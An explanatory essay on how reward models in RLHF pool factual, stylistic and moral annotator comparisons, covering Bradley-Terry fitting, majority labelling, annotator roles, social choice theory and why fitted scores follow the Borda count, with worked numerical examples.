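# Pooling factual, stylistic and moral comparisons in a single reward model

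## How human comparisons are turned into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. People look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT after it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several training stages. Developers also train the model to imitate written examples, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

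The people who do the judging are annotators, or labelers, and most of them are contractors. A *comparison* is an annotator's judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Here are three comparisons that could sit in one dataset:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day? | At most 4 grams | At most 8 grams |
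| How do I make lentil soup? | The recipe as numbered steps | The same recipe as a chatty paragraph |
| Is the death penalty ever justified? | An argument that it never is | An argument that it sometimes is |

Each of the three comparisons consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The table has no column showing that a pharmacist could settle the paracetamol question, that the soup preference depends on how someone likes recipes to be written, or that an annotator with other moral convictions might have chosen the other answer on the death penalty.

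Lambert describes mathematical datasets in which the chosen response is a correct solution and the rejected response is an incorrect one, so a program can label the pairs without an annotator. In human comparisons, Lambert adds, "chosen" often means only "better than the other response shown". If two answers about paracetamol were both wrong, one would still be marked as chosen.

### Fitting the score

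A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one score for the whole response. A *pooled reward model* is a single reward model trained with one loss on several kinds of comparisons.

The comparisons contain choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. That something is nearly always the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

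$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the responses, *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores is the *reward gap*. When the gap is zero, an annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and the larger the gap, the more likely they are to pick the higher-scoring one.

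Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice developers minimise the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

with *y_c* for the chosen response and *y_r* for the rejected one.

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses, seven choose A, three choose B, and the dataset keeps all ten judgments. Each judgment pulls the gap towards the chosen response with a strength of one minus the probability that the model currently gives to that choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the seven judgments for A each pull with a strength of 0.3, and the three for B each pull with a strength of 0.7. Both sides total 2.1, so the gap doesn't change. σ equals 0.7 when the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85.

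*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the difference between two responses' rewards as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other. If one response wins 90% of the comparisons, the gap is about 2.2, and if it wins 99%, the gap is about 4.6. If the choice is unanimous, no finite gap is large enough, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart until other comparisons, or the limits of the network and its training, stop it.

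(Real datasets rarely hold ten judgments of the same pair. Most pairs have a handful or just one, and the network has to infer the odds from other pairs that resemble it.)

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response about paracetamol would change none of the probabilities. A dosage answer and a recipe that both score 3 are therefore not necessarily equally good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

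### Training against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model. They could simply reward high scores, but the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, mostly ones that the starting model or its relatives wrote, and its scores become less reliable further away. The usual objective therefore charges the language model for leaving its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

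$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

π is the language model in training and π_ref is the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets its price. Besides keeping the model where the scores are reliable, the penalty helps to preserve variety in its answers.

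This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to one. Reinforcement learning targets this solution but only approximates it in practice. Here too, adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because *Z*(*x*) absorbs it.

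For any two responses, the formula multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β). In the seven-to-three case, if the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, then with β = 1 the odds at the optimum are 7 to 3. A makes up 70% of the answers that are either A or B, which matches the annotators' share. With β = 0.5 the odds are squared and A's share rises to about 84%. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and B almost never appears. The annotators' split is the same throughout, and so is the arithmetic, whether A and B are two doses or two views of the death penalty.

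Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the starting model's, plus a term that cancels in any comparison. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

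### What goes into the data

The paracetamol, soup and death penalty examples are invented, but such mixtures are common. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Requests to generate text, such as a short story, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, and question answering, brainstorming and chat accounted for most of the rest. By another classification, 19.4% of the training prompts were closed-domain tasks (summarising a supplied text, for example), 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. These shares are rough, because the categories changed during the project and some prompts lack labels for some categories. If the 1.1% holds for the whole set, about 365 prompts asked for a moral judgment. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons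 per prompt, so even this small share would have supplied a few thousand comparisons, which went into the same loss as all the others.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent public dataset from NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. General tasks make up 46% of it, and the rest covers code, languages other than English, and science and mathematics. Annotators had to flag and skip requests for unsafe content or for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would have skipped the paracetamol question. The guidelines have no flag for contested moral or political questions as such.

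The instructions given to labelers also affect what a comparison measures. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions still allowed a much more helpful answer to win if it was only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. If one answer is clear and friendly but contains a small error in a dose, and another is stiff but accurate, a conscientious labeler could choose the first under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions.

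Other instructions leave the weighing to the annotator. In an evaluation check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people considered instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality, and then made one choice. Under the more detailed guidelines of Wang and colleagues, annotators first rate each response separately for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then state which response they prefer and how strongly, from −3 to +3. Lambert notes that even when annotators grade the strength of their preference, developers commonly keep only its direction for training.

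Annotators sometimes disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the answers, which draw on a user's earlier conversations, are probably harder to judge than most. Still, the result suggests that part of the disagreement in a dataset would remain even if everybody wanted the same things.

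Researchers usually ask several people to compare the same pair of responses and keep the majority's choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a typical procedure for comparing long research reports. At least three annotators judge each pair, they may not declare a tie, and the majority vote decides. According to the guidelines, this "absorbs residual ambiguity".

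Wang and colleagues use a variant in which three to five annotators score each pair and only the three closest scores are kept. If four annotators give −3, 1, 2 and 2, the −3 is dropped and the other three scores average to 2 after rounding. If even the three closest scores lie more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues discard the pair, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The rule treats these two different causes of disagreement the same way.

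Majority labelling changes what the reward model learns. If the dataset stores only the majority's choice among the ten annotators in the earlier example, the pair goes into training once, as A over B, just as it would after a unanimous vote. Suppose instead that 70% of all potential annotators prefer A, and that each label is the majority vote of a random panel of three. A then wins 78.4% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to about 1.29, although nobody's preference has changed.

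Once annotators' labels have been merged into one, the individual labels often cannot be recovered. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets with several annotators per item keep each annotator's label. MultiPref is one that does, and two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* took a majority label from each group and found that the groups disagreed on a substantial share of the comparisons, even though both ranked the six language models under test in the same order. A pair's label therefore depends partly on whom the developers hired.

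The same reward model scores the paracetamol answer, the soup recipe and the argument about the death penalty, and the gap between each score and that of the rejected response represents the odds that an annotator would prefer it. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that developers compress into this one number. It is unclear what the number means when the annotators behind it were answering different questions.

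## Factual, stylistic and moral comparisons and what each is evidence of

The paracetamol, soup and death penalty comparisons differ in what would settle them. Eight grams of paracetamol would still be too much even if nine in ten annotators chose the answer that gives that dose. In the soup comparison, a preference for numbered steps can't be mistaken in that way. People who have thought hard about the death penalty still disagree about it, and they would also disagree about who could settle the question for them.

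Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts annotation tasks by the standard that applies to each, in much this way:

- A *factual* comparison has a standard that holds whatever anyone believes, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose.
- In a *stylistic* comparison, the wants or values of a person or a community set the standard. Tone, length and layout belong here. So does offensiveness, if a word is offensive only because some group of people takes it that way.
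- In a *moral* comparison, reasonable people persistently disagree and no accepted standard settles the matter. Many political comparisons are of this kind.

"Moral" is a loose name for the last group, because some moral comparisons aren't contested in the way that matters here. For example, almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't help a man track his ex-wife's car, so annotators will mostly choose the same response.

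### Mistakes or votes

Suppose again that seven annotators prefer answer A and three prefer answer B. The three may have made a mistake, or they may want something different. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting that disagree about which is the case, and both apply to annotators.

On the *truth-tracking reading*, one answer is better whatever annotators think, and each comparison is a noisy observation of that fact. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who assumed that each voter ranks two candidates correctly with some probability above one half. If each of the ten annotators is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a seven-to-three vote for A makes it about 30 times as likely as B to be correct. Under these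 assumptions, adding voters makes the majority verdict more reliable, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

On the *preference-aggregation reading*, the comparisons are votes or wants with no further correct answer behind them, and the point of combining them is to find an acceptable compromise. Three annotators in ten want B. Asking a thousand more people would show more exactly how many want B, but it would never turn them into people who had made an error. (This reading also assumes that annotators have a want to report, and on an unfamiliar moral question some may not.)

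The arithmetic is the same whichever reading a developer has in mind. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that any voting rule that scores candidates by their place in each ranking and adds up the scores also picks the most probable correct winner under some assumption about how voters err. Two committees using the same rule on the same ballots would therefore choose the same winner, even if one wanted a compromise and the other wanted the correct answer. Likewise, the Bradley-Terry model's 70% for answer A can be either the chance that an annotator sees correctly which answer is better or the share of annotators who want A.

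Researchers have mostly assumed the truth-tracking reading, often without saying so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods are based on the assumption that people's preferences reflect a ground-truth reward "up to noise". Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this assumption makes annotators interchangeable, since they all measure the same quantity. They argue that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. The fitted scores then fix a trade-off between competing values and hide how it was made.

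Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, identify two problems for a reward model. It must generalise from the responses people have judged to new ones, and it must combine the judgements of people who disagree. Researchers have worked almost entirely on generalisation, which is reasonable only if annotators don't meaningfully disagree. For the second problem, Dai and Fleisig turn to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. Social choice theorists test voting rules against principles, for example that if everybody prefers A to B, the outcome should rank A above B. They designed these principles for decisions that have no obvious correct answer, so the principles are better suited to whether the death penalty is right than to how much paracetamol is safe. A voting rule could satisfy many of them and still favour a response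 that recommends an unsafe dose, such as 8 grams.

The truth-tracking reading fits factual comparisons most obviously, but it can also apply to stylistic comparisons, which may seem to call only for preference aggregation. What a population wants is itself a fact, and a sample of annotators can misrepresent it. Six annotators who all like emojis are poor evidence of what most users like, even though none of the six is wrong about their own taste.

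### Three roles for annotators

Coyne begins by asking why developers should change a model's behaviour because of annotators they disagree with. He finds three possible roles for annotators, and the answer is different for each.

If the role is *extension*, developers have no reason to defer to the annotators. The annotators stand in for designers who can't judge tens of thousands of responses themselves, and their job is to choose as the designers would. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. They answered labelers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring.

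If the annotators' role is to provide *evidence*, they know something that the designers don't, and ignoring them would be irrational. The evidence may concern a fact, such as a dose, or what a community believes or prefers. Coyne places early work at Anthropic in this category. The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't select workers for agreement on those choices.

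If the annotators' role is *authority*, their decision counts because of who made it. A town council's vote on where to put a bus stop gives the town's engineers a reason to build it there, even if they think another site would be better. Annotators with authority likewise give developers a reason to act without persuading them that anything is true. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". He thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority, and says a group can acquire it only if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

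The role affects nearly every decision in collecting comparisons. The table follows Coyne, with the questions reworded to fit the examples used so far.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check quality | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits our policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other annotators | Keep one verdict |
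| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, which dose is right? | Compare annotators with one another | Keep one verdict |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or people who know the population well | Which answer would most people find offensive? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

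Under the extension model, where annotators stand in for the designers, an annotator who regularly disagrees with the designers would lose the job. Under the authority model, where annotators represent a wider population, removing that annotator would defeat the purpose of drawing a representative sample.

The table also affects how to interpret agreement among labelers, a common measure of quality. The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers indicates how much error remains if the labelers are standing in for the same group of designers. If they were instead a sample of the public, the same figure would describe how divided the public is, and a developer who tried to raise it by retraining or replacing annotators would be falsifying the sample.

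Majority labels can likewise help or harm. In the earlier example, majority votes raised A's share of the labels from 70% to 78.4%. If A is the correct dose and each vote is an independent attempt to identify it, the labels have become more accurate. If the labels are meant to record what a population likes, they now overstate A's popularity by 8.4 percentage points. Under authority, Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable default, partly because people who lose one vote may win the next. That defence is weaker for a minority that loses every time, and he notes that some philosophers reject it.

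### Pipelines that work against themselves

Coyne surveys published pipelines and finds all three roles, usually undefended and sometimes combined in ways that conflict, which he calls *self-defeat*. A team might want annotators to reflect community standards but dismiss those who disagree with the designers. In one of his smaller real cases, researchers at Anthropic wanted crowdworkers' independent judgment but made it less independent by discussing hard cases with them on Slack.

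A special case, *fragmentation*, comes from vague instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own view. If labelers read it differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. That is plausible, but he reports no experiment that varies the instructions. People can also be inconsistent when the instructions stay the same, as did the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who changed their own choices within three days.

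A third failure, *misattribution*, concerns what developers tell the public. A company might announce that experts or citizens shaped its model while its own staff controlled the instructions, the hiring and the final decisions. Responsibility for harmful answers would then appear to have shifted to the annotators, though most of it would remain with the company.

Evidence and extension can be combined when designers want their model to get doses right, because extending their judgment then means hiring pharmacists. Evidence and authority can also be combined. For example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because the court chose the jurors at random. In Coyne's view, authority and extension can't be combined, because a panel that the designers select, coach and overrule isn't independent of them.

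His case against mixing roles is conceptual. He shows that the roles have different targets but doesn't measure what happens to a model when a team confuses the roles. The harm presumably depends on how much the targets differ. Designers, pharmacists and the public all want the correct dose of paracetamol, so an unclear instruction does little harm there. On the death penalty, it matters a great deal whether an annotator is reporting company policy, public opinion or a personal conviction.

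### Which role for which question

Coyne recommends a role for annotators on each of four kinds of question. They should supply evidence about the facts when judging accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct, and evidence about the community's views when judging offensiveness, such as whether to repeat offensive words from popular songs. When judging style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, they should extend the designers' judgment, perhaps adding what they know about customers. They should exercise authority on political controversy.

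He defends the first recommendation by arguing that designers know no more about dosage than annotators do. But many crowdworkers know no more than the designers, so the recommendation works only if developers also follow his selection rule and hire annotators with medical knowledge.

More surprisingly, Coyne leaves decisions about style to the designers, because the product is theirs, they have a reputation to protect, and nobody else has a moral claim to be consulted about how excited it sounds. If people's wants set the standard for a tone, one might expect developers to ask the people who will read it. So the kind of comparison doesn't determine the annotators' role by itself. That role also depends on who is entitled to decide, and a user who finds the chosen tone grating might disagree with Coyne about that.

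Accountability can also be a reason to prefer extension, which leaves no doubt that the developers are responsible for what their model does. A demand for democratic control is a reason to prefer authority.

### Comparisons that belong to more than one kind

Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, so the example seems to be a factual question misclassified as a political one. Coyne's table of recommendations concedes that there is an objective fact, while his discussion of political controversy suggests there may be none. Whether the comparison is factual depends on the responses being compared. If one response names Biden and the other names Donald Trump, the comparison is factual and no panel has the authority to decide it. If one names Biden and the other politely declines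 to discuss elections, both may be free of false statements, and the choice depends on when an assistant should withhold a true answer rather than on who won. Coyne leaves that choice to the public, though one may doubt that he is right to, since a majority could vote for silence about a plain fact.

Refusals usually raise several questions at once. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and one response explains how while the other refuses, saying that lock-picking is illegal everywhere. That claim is a factual one, and it is false. How often such explanations help burglars is also a factual question, though a hard one to answer. Whether the refusal sounds preachy depends on the reader. Reasonable people differ on whether a small risk of burglary justifies turning away people who have locked themselves out. The annotator makes one choice, and the dataset doesn't record which of these considerations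 decided it.

Comparisons of code contain the same mixture in a less political form. Suppose one program passes every test but has single-letter names and no comments, while another is easy to read but fails on 29 February. Tests can settle which program is correct, and the programmers who will maintain it are the best judges of whether they can read it. But neither the tests nor the programmers' tastes determine how much correctness to give up for readability, which would be different for a script that somebody will run once and a payroll system.

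Suppose a woman asks whether her father would have lived if she had called a doctor on Monday. One response is that he probably would have, and that she should have called. The other is that nobody could have known. The first is medically accurate and the second isn't. A doctor could confirm that, and the woman herself is the best judge of which one hurts. But whether honesty should come before comfort here is a moral question, so annotators who agree about both the medicine and the hurt could still choose different responses.

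The terms "factual", "stylistic" and "moral" describe qualities of a response, such as its accuracy, readability or kindness. A whole comparison often doesn't fit just one of these kinds. The paracetamol, soup and death penalty comparisons each seemed to fit one only because the two responses differed in a single respect. If the chatty recipe had also given the wrong cooking time for lentils, the soup comparison would have been partly factual. "Factual comparison" is therefore shorthand for a comparison between responses that differ mainly in a quality with an independent standard.

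In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize developers for conflating judgments about a specific norm with preferences "all things considered". An annotator asked "Which answer is more accurate?" has to judge only accuracy, whereas one asked "Which answer do you prefer?" can weigh accuracy against everything else. Coyne observes that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and he recommends that developers collect annotations separately for each dimension, using the role that suits it. He accepts that someone must still decide how much each dimension counts.

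### Objections to the division

A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, could object that the division assumes what is in dispute. If there is a truth about the death penalty, annotators' judgments may be evidence of it, just as their judgments about doses are evidence of the correct dose. Coyne allows in places that annotators could give evidence about moral facts, but he rules this out where "no independent standard, objective or social, settles the matter". A realist would say that an independent standard exists but people haven't agreed on what it requires.

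*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) shows how one might collect moral judgments in this spirit. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about the values that should guide answers to three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was *wiser* in that context. The values of women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts, and 89% of participants thought the final result was fair. People can evidently treat one moral judgment as better than another, and accept a result that doesn't favour their own. The result doesn't show that the highest-ranked values are correct, since participants' judgments were the only test.

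According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the jury theorem covers only decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and whether values and preferences can be is controversial. Even if they can, as realists hold, the theorem also requires voters who are right more often than not. Developers can check annotators' answers about paracetamol against pharmacological findings, but they can check answers about the death penalty only against other people's moral judgments. So they can't tell whether annotators are right about the death penalty 70% of the time or 30%, and at 30% a larger majority would be more likely to be wrong.

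So the division is compatible with moral realism if it rests on which standards people can actually use and leaves open which truths exist. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to identify the true ones. He also insists that studying what people choose or believe is not enough to work out what an AI system ought to do, because people could be mistaken. A realist would agree, but this gives little support to the hope that enough comparisons will reveal the moral truth.

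A sceptic could attack the authority role instead. Klingefjord and colleagues say that typical RLHF comparisons come from a few paid contractors, who are instructed by even fewer of the developer's employees. It is hard to see why anyone else should accept their verdict on the death penalty. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with authority over them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But a company can dissolve its panel whenever the panel becomes inconvenient, whereas an agency is usually backed by statute. The developer would also have to decide which public the panel should represent. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect and suggest citizens' assemblies or elected representatives as ways of choosing a smaller group. Either would be a large undertaking for a model with users in a hundred countries. The sceptic seems right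 about most existing annotators, who don't meet Coyne's conditions, so his authority role is better understood as a proposal for what developers could build.

The hardest objection to answer is that some questions fit more than one category. Economists use data to study whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, so the question has an independent standard, yet informed people persistently disagree about it, often along political lines. It therefore meets the definitions of both a factual and a moral question. A developer who classes it as factual will hire economists, keep the majority's answer and treat dissenters as mistaken, while one who classes it as moral will recruit a cross-section of the public and count the dissent. Conitzer and colleagues worry that someone could correct annotators' answers for psychological biases as a way to remove inconvenient feedback, and a developer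 could abuse the power to class a question as factual in the same way.

Developers who train one reward model on every comparison in the same way still have to choose which annotators to hire, what to ask them and how to handle disagreement, and each choice suits some kinds of comparison better than others. For example, Wang and colleagues discard a pair when its annotators' scores are too far apart. This can remove a question on which the public is deeply divided, even though nobody has judged whether it is moral, factual or a matter of taste.

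## What one likelihood estimates from each kind of comparison

Suppose 100 annotators each compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 70 choose A. In one case the prompt asks for a drug dose, A is correct, and every annotator has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. In the other case the prompt asks for a recipe, nobody makes mistakes, and 30% of the people whom the developers might have recruited like B better. In both cases each label is an independent draw that comes out as A with probability 0.7. The log-likelihood of a reward gap *g* is therefore the same function:

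$$\ell(g) = 70\,\log \sigma(g) + 30\,\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

The likelihood peaks at *g* = ln(7/3), about 0.85, whether the 30 annotators were wrong or just wanted something else. It is also the same in both cases at every other value of *g*, so a million more labels of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two cases apart.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call whatever affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. They write an annotator's utility as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *a* is a response and *z* is the hidden context. It could be the annotator's identity, a momentary lapse, or the instructions the annotator was following. The data then depend only on an average over *z*:

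$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

with ties counting as half. Once *z* has been averaged out, a lapse and a taste look the same.

### More votes on a fact and on a taste

What a developer should do with the 70:30 split depends on which case it is. For a fact, Condorcet's jury theorem applies. If each annotator picks the correct one of two answers with the same probability *p* above one half, independently of the others, then the probability that a majority of *n* annotators is right,

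$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k} \quad (n \text{ odd}),$$

rises with *n* and approaches one. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time.

When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If a worked solution contains an error that most people miss, *p* might be 0.4, and a majority vote would then be right about 25% of the time with 11 people and only about 2% of the time with 101. With unlimited labels, the reward model would score the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the right one.

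Annotators' independence matters as much as their competence. If all 11 look up the dose on the same mistaken web page, their majority vote is no more reliable than one annotator's answer. Independence also fails, less severely, when some questions are harder than others. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average competence is still 0.7, but a majority of 11 is right on only about 80% of questions. With larger panels, that figure falls towards 75%, because they get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

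The Bradley-Terry gap estimates how often an annotator picks A, not how sure we should be that A is correct. If *p* is known to be 0.7 and both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote for A adds 0.85 to the log odds that A is correct, and each vote for B subtracts 0.85. After a 70:30 vote those log odds are about 34, or odds of hundreds of trillions to one, but the fitted gap is still 0.85, the same as after a 7:3 vote. A language model trained to the optimum at β = 1, from even starting odds, would still give the wrong dose three times in ten.

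For a question of taste, the gap of 0.85 is roughly what the developer wanted to know, since it corresponds to the 70% of annotators who prefer A. More votes only make the estimate of that share more precise, reducing its standard error from about 14 percentage points with 11 annotators to 1.4 with a thousand. How to serve the 30% who prefer B is then a question of product design or fairness. Replacing individual votes with majority labels would distort the share, and larger panels would distort it more. With panels of 11, A wins 92% of the labels and the gap rises to about 2.5.

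### Why the scores follow Borda count

With only two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that most annotators chose. With three or more, it has to place all the responses on a single scale, and it can score one response above another even though most annotators preferred the other.

The *Borda count* of a response is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count. They assume a finite set of responses, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited comparisons, and a model that can give each response any score. They also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

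The proof is short. Ignoring the penalty, differentiate the loss with respect to the score of response *a* and set the result to zero:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The right side is the number of other responses that *a* beats on average, and the left side is the fitted model's prediction of that number. Training therefore gets every response's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding one half to both sides, for *a* compared with itself, turns the left side into *f*(*r*(*a*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*c*)) over all responses *c*. Because *f* is increasing and is the same for every response, a response with a larger total must have a larger score.

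The result is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and the theorem, in nearly its present form, to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues.

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the response with the higher score wins both the majority vote and the Borda count, so the theorem poses no problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if hidden context adds independent random noise from the same distribution to every response's utility, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Random misclicks and lapses of concentration may come close to this, but misconceptions and tastes don't, because they favour particular responses.

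Their synthetic experiment shows how far the scores can then depart from average utility. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin toss makes it worth either twice its number or nothing, so average utility keeps rising. The Borda count, however, halves at 0.8, because options above 0.8 lose to all those below whenever the toss makes them worth nothing. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

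The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how much anyone cares. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few need the information badly. Because of the majority's mild preference, mentioning the grant scores lower than leaving it out.

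### Three answers, two groups

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to both B and C. But on average, A beats 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 of the other two responses, B beats 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and C beats only 0.45, so B gets the highest score. With A's score set to zero, the equations above give B about 0.53 and C about −0.99.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
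|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A add up to the correct 1.10, but the model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A when only 45% do.

Now suppose the responses are daily limits for paracetamol: 4 grams (A), 6 grams (B) and 7 grams (C). The 55% know that the limit is 4 grams, the other 45% believe it is 6, and everybody prefers the answer closer to their belief. A majority chooses the correct limit over each alternative, but the reward model scores 6 grams highest.

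Majority labels would prevent this. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to majority labels produces *Copeland's rule*, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A, the 4-gram answer, ranks first. A developer who thinks majority voting only removes noise has therefore changed the voting rule, and in this case the winner.

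Majority labels aren't always the better way to find the truth, though. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that rules such as Borda count pick the most probable correct winner under some assumption about errors. In the example, suppose annotators are twice as likely to give any particular ranking with the correct answer first as one with it second, and twice as likely again to put it second as third. With 11 annotators ranking A, B, C and nine ranking B, C, A, the likelihoods that A and B are correct are proportional to 2²² and 2²⁹ respectively. B is 128 times as likely, because nine people put A last and nobody puts B last. If annotators instead judge each pair correctly with the same probability above one half, as Condorcet assumed, the most probable ranking is A, B, C.

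So the same ballots can favour either dose, depending on how people make mistakes. Neither assumption really fits the example, in which nine people share one misconception. A developer would need to know something about the annotators before choosing between the rules.

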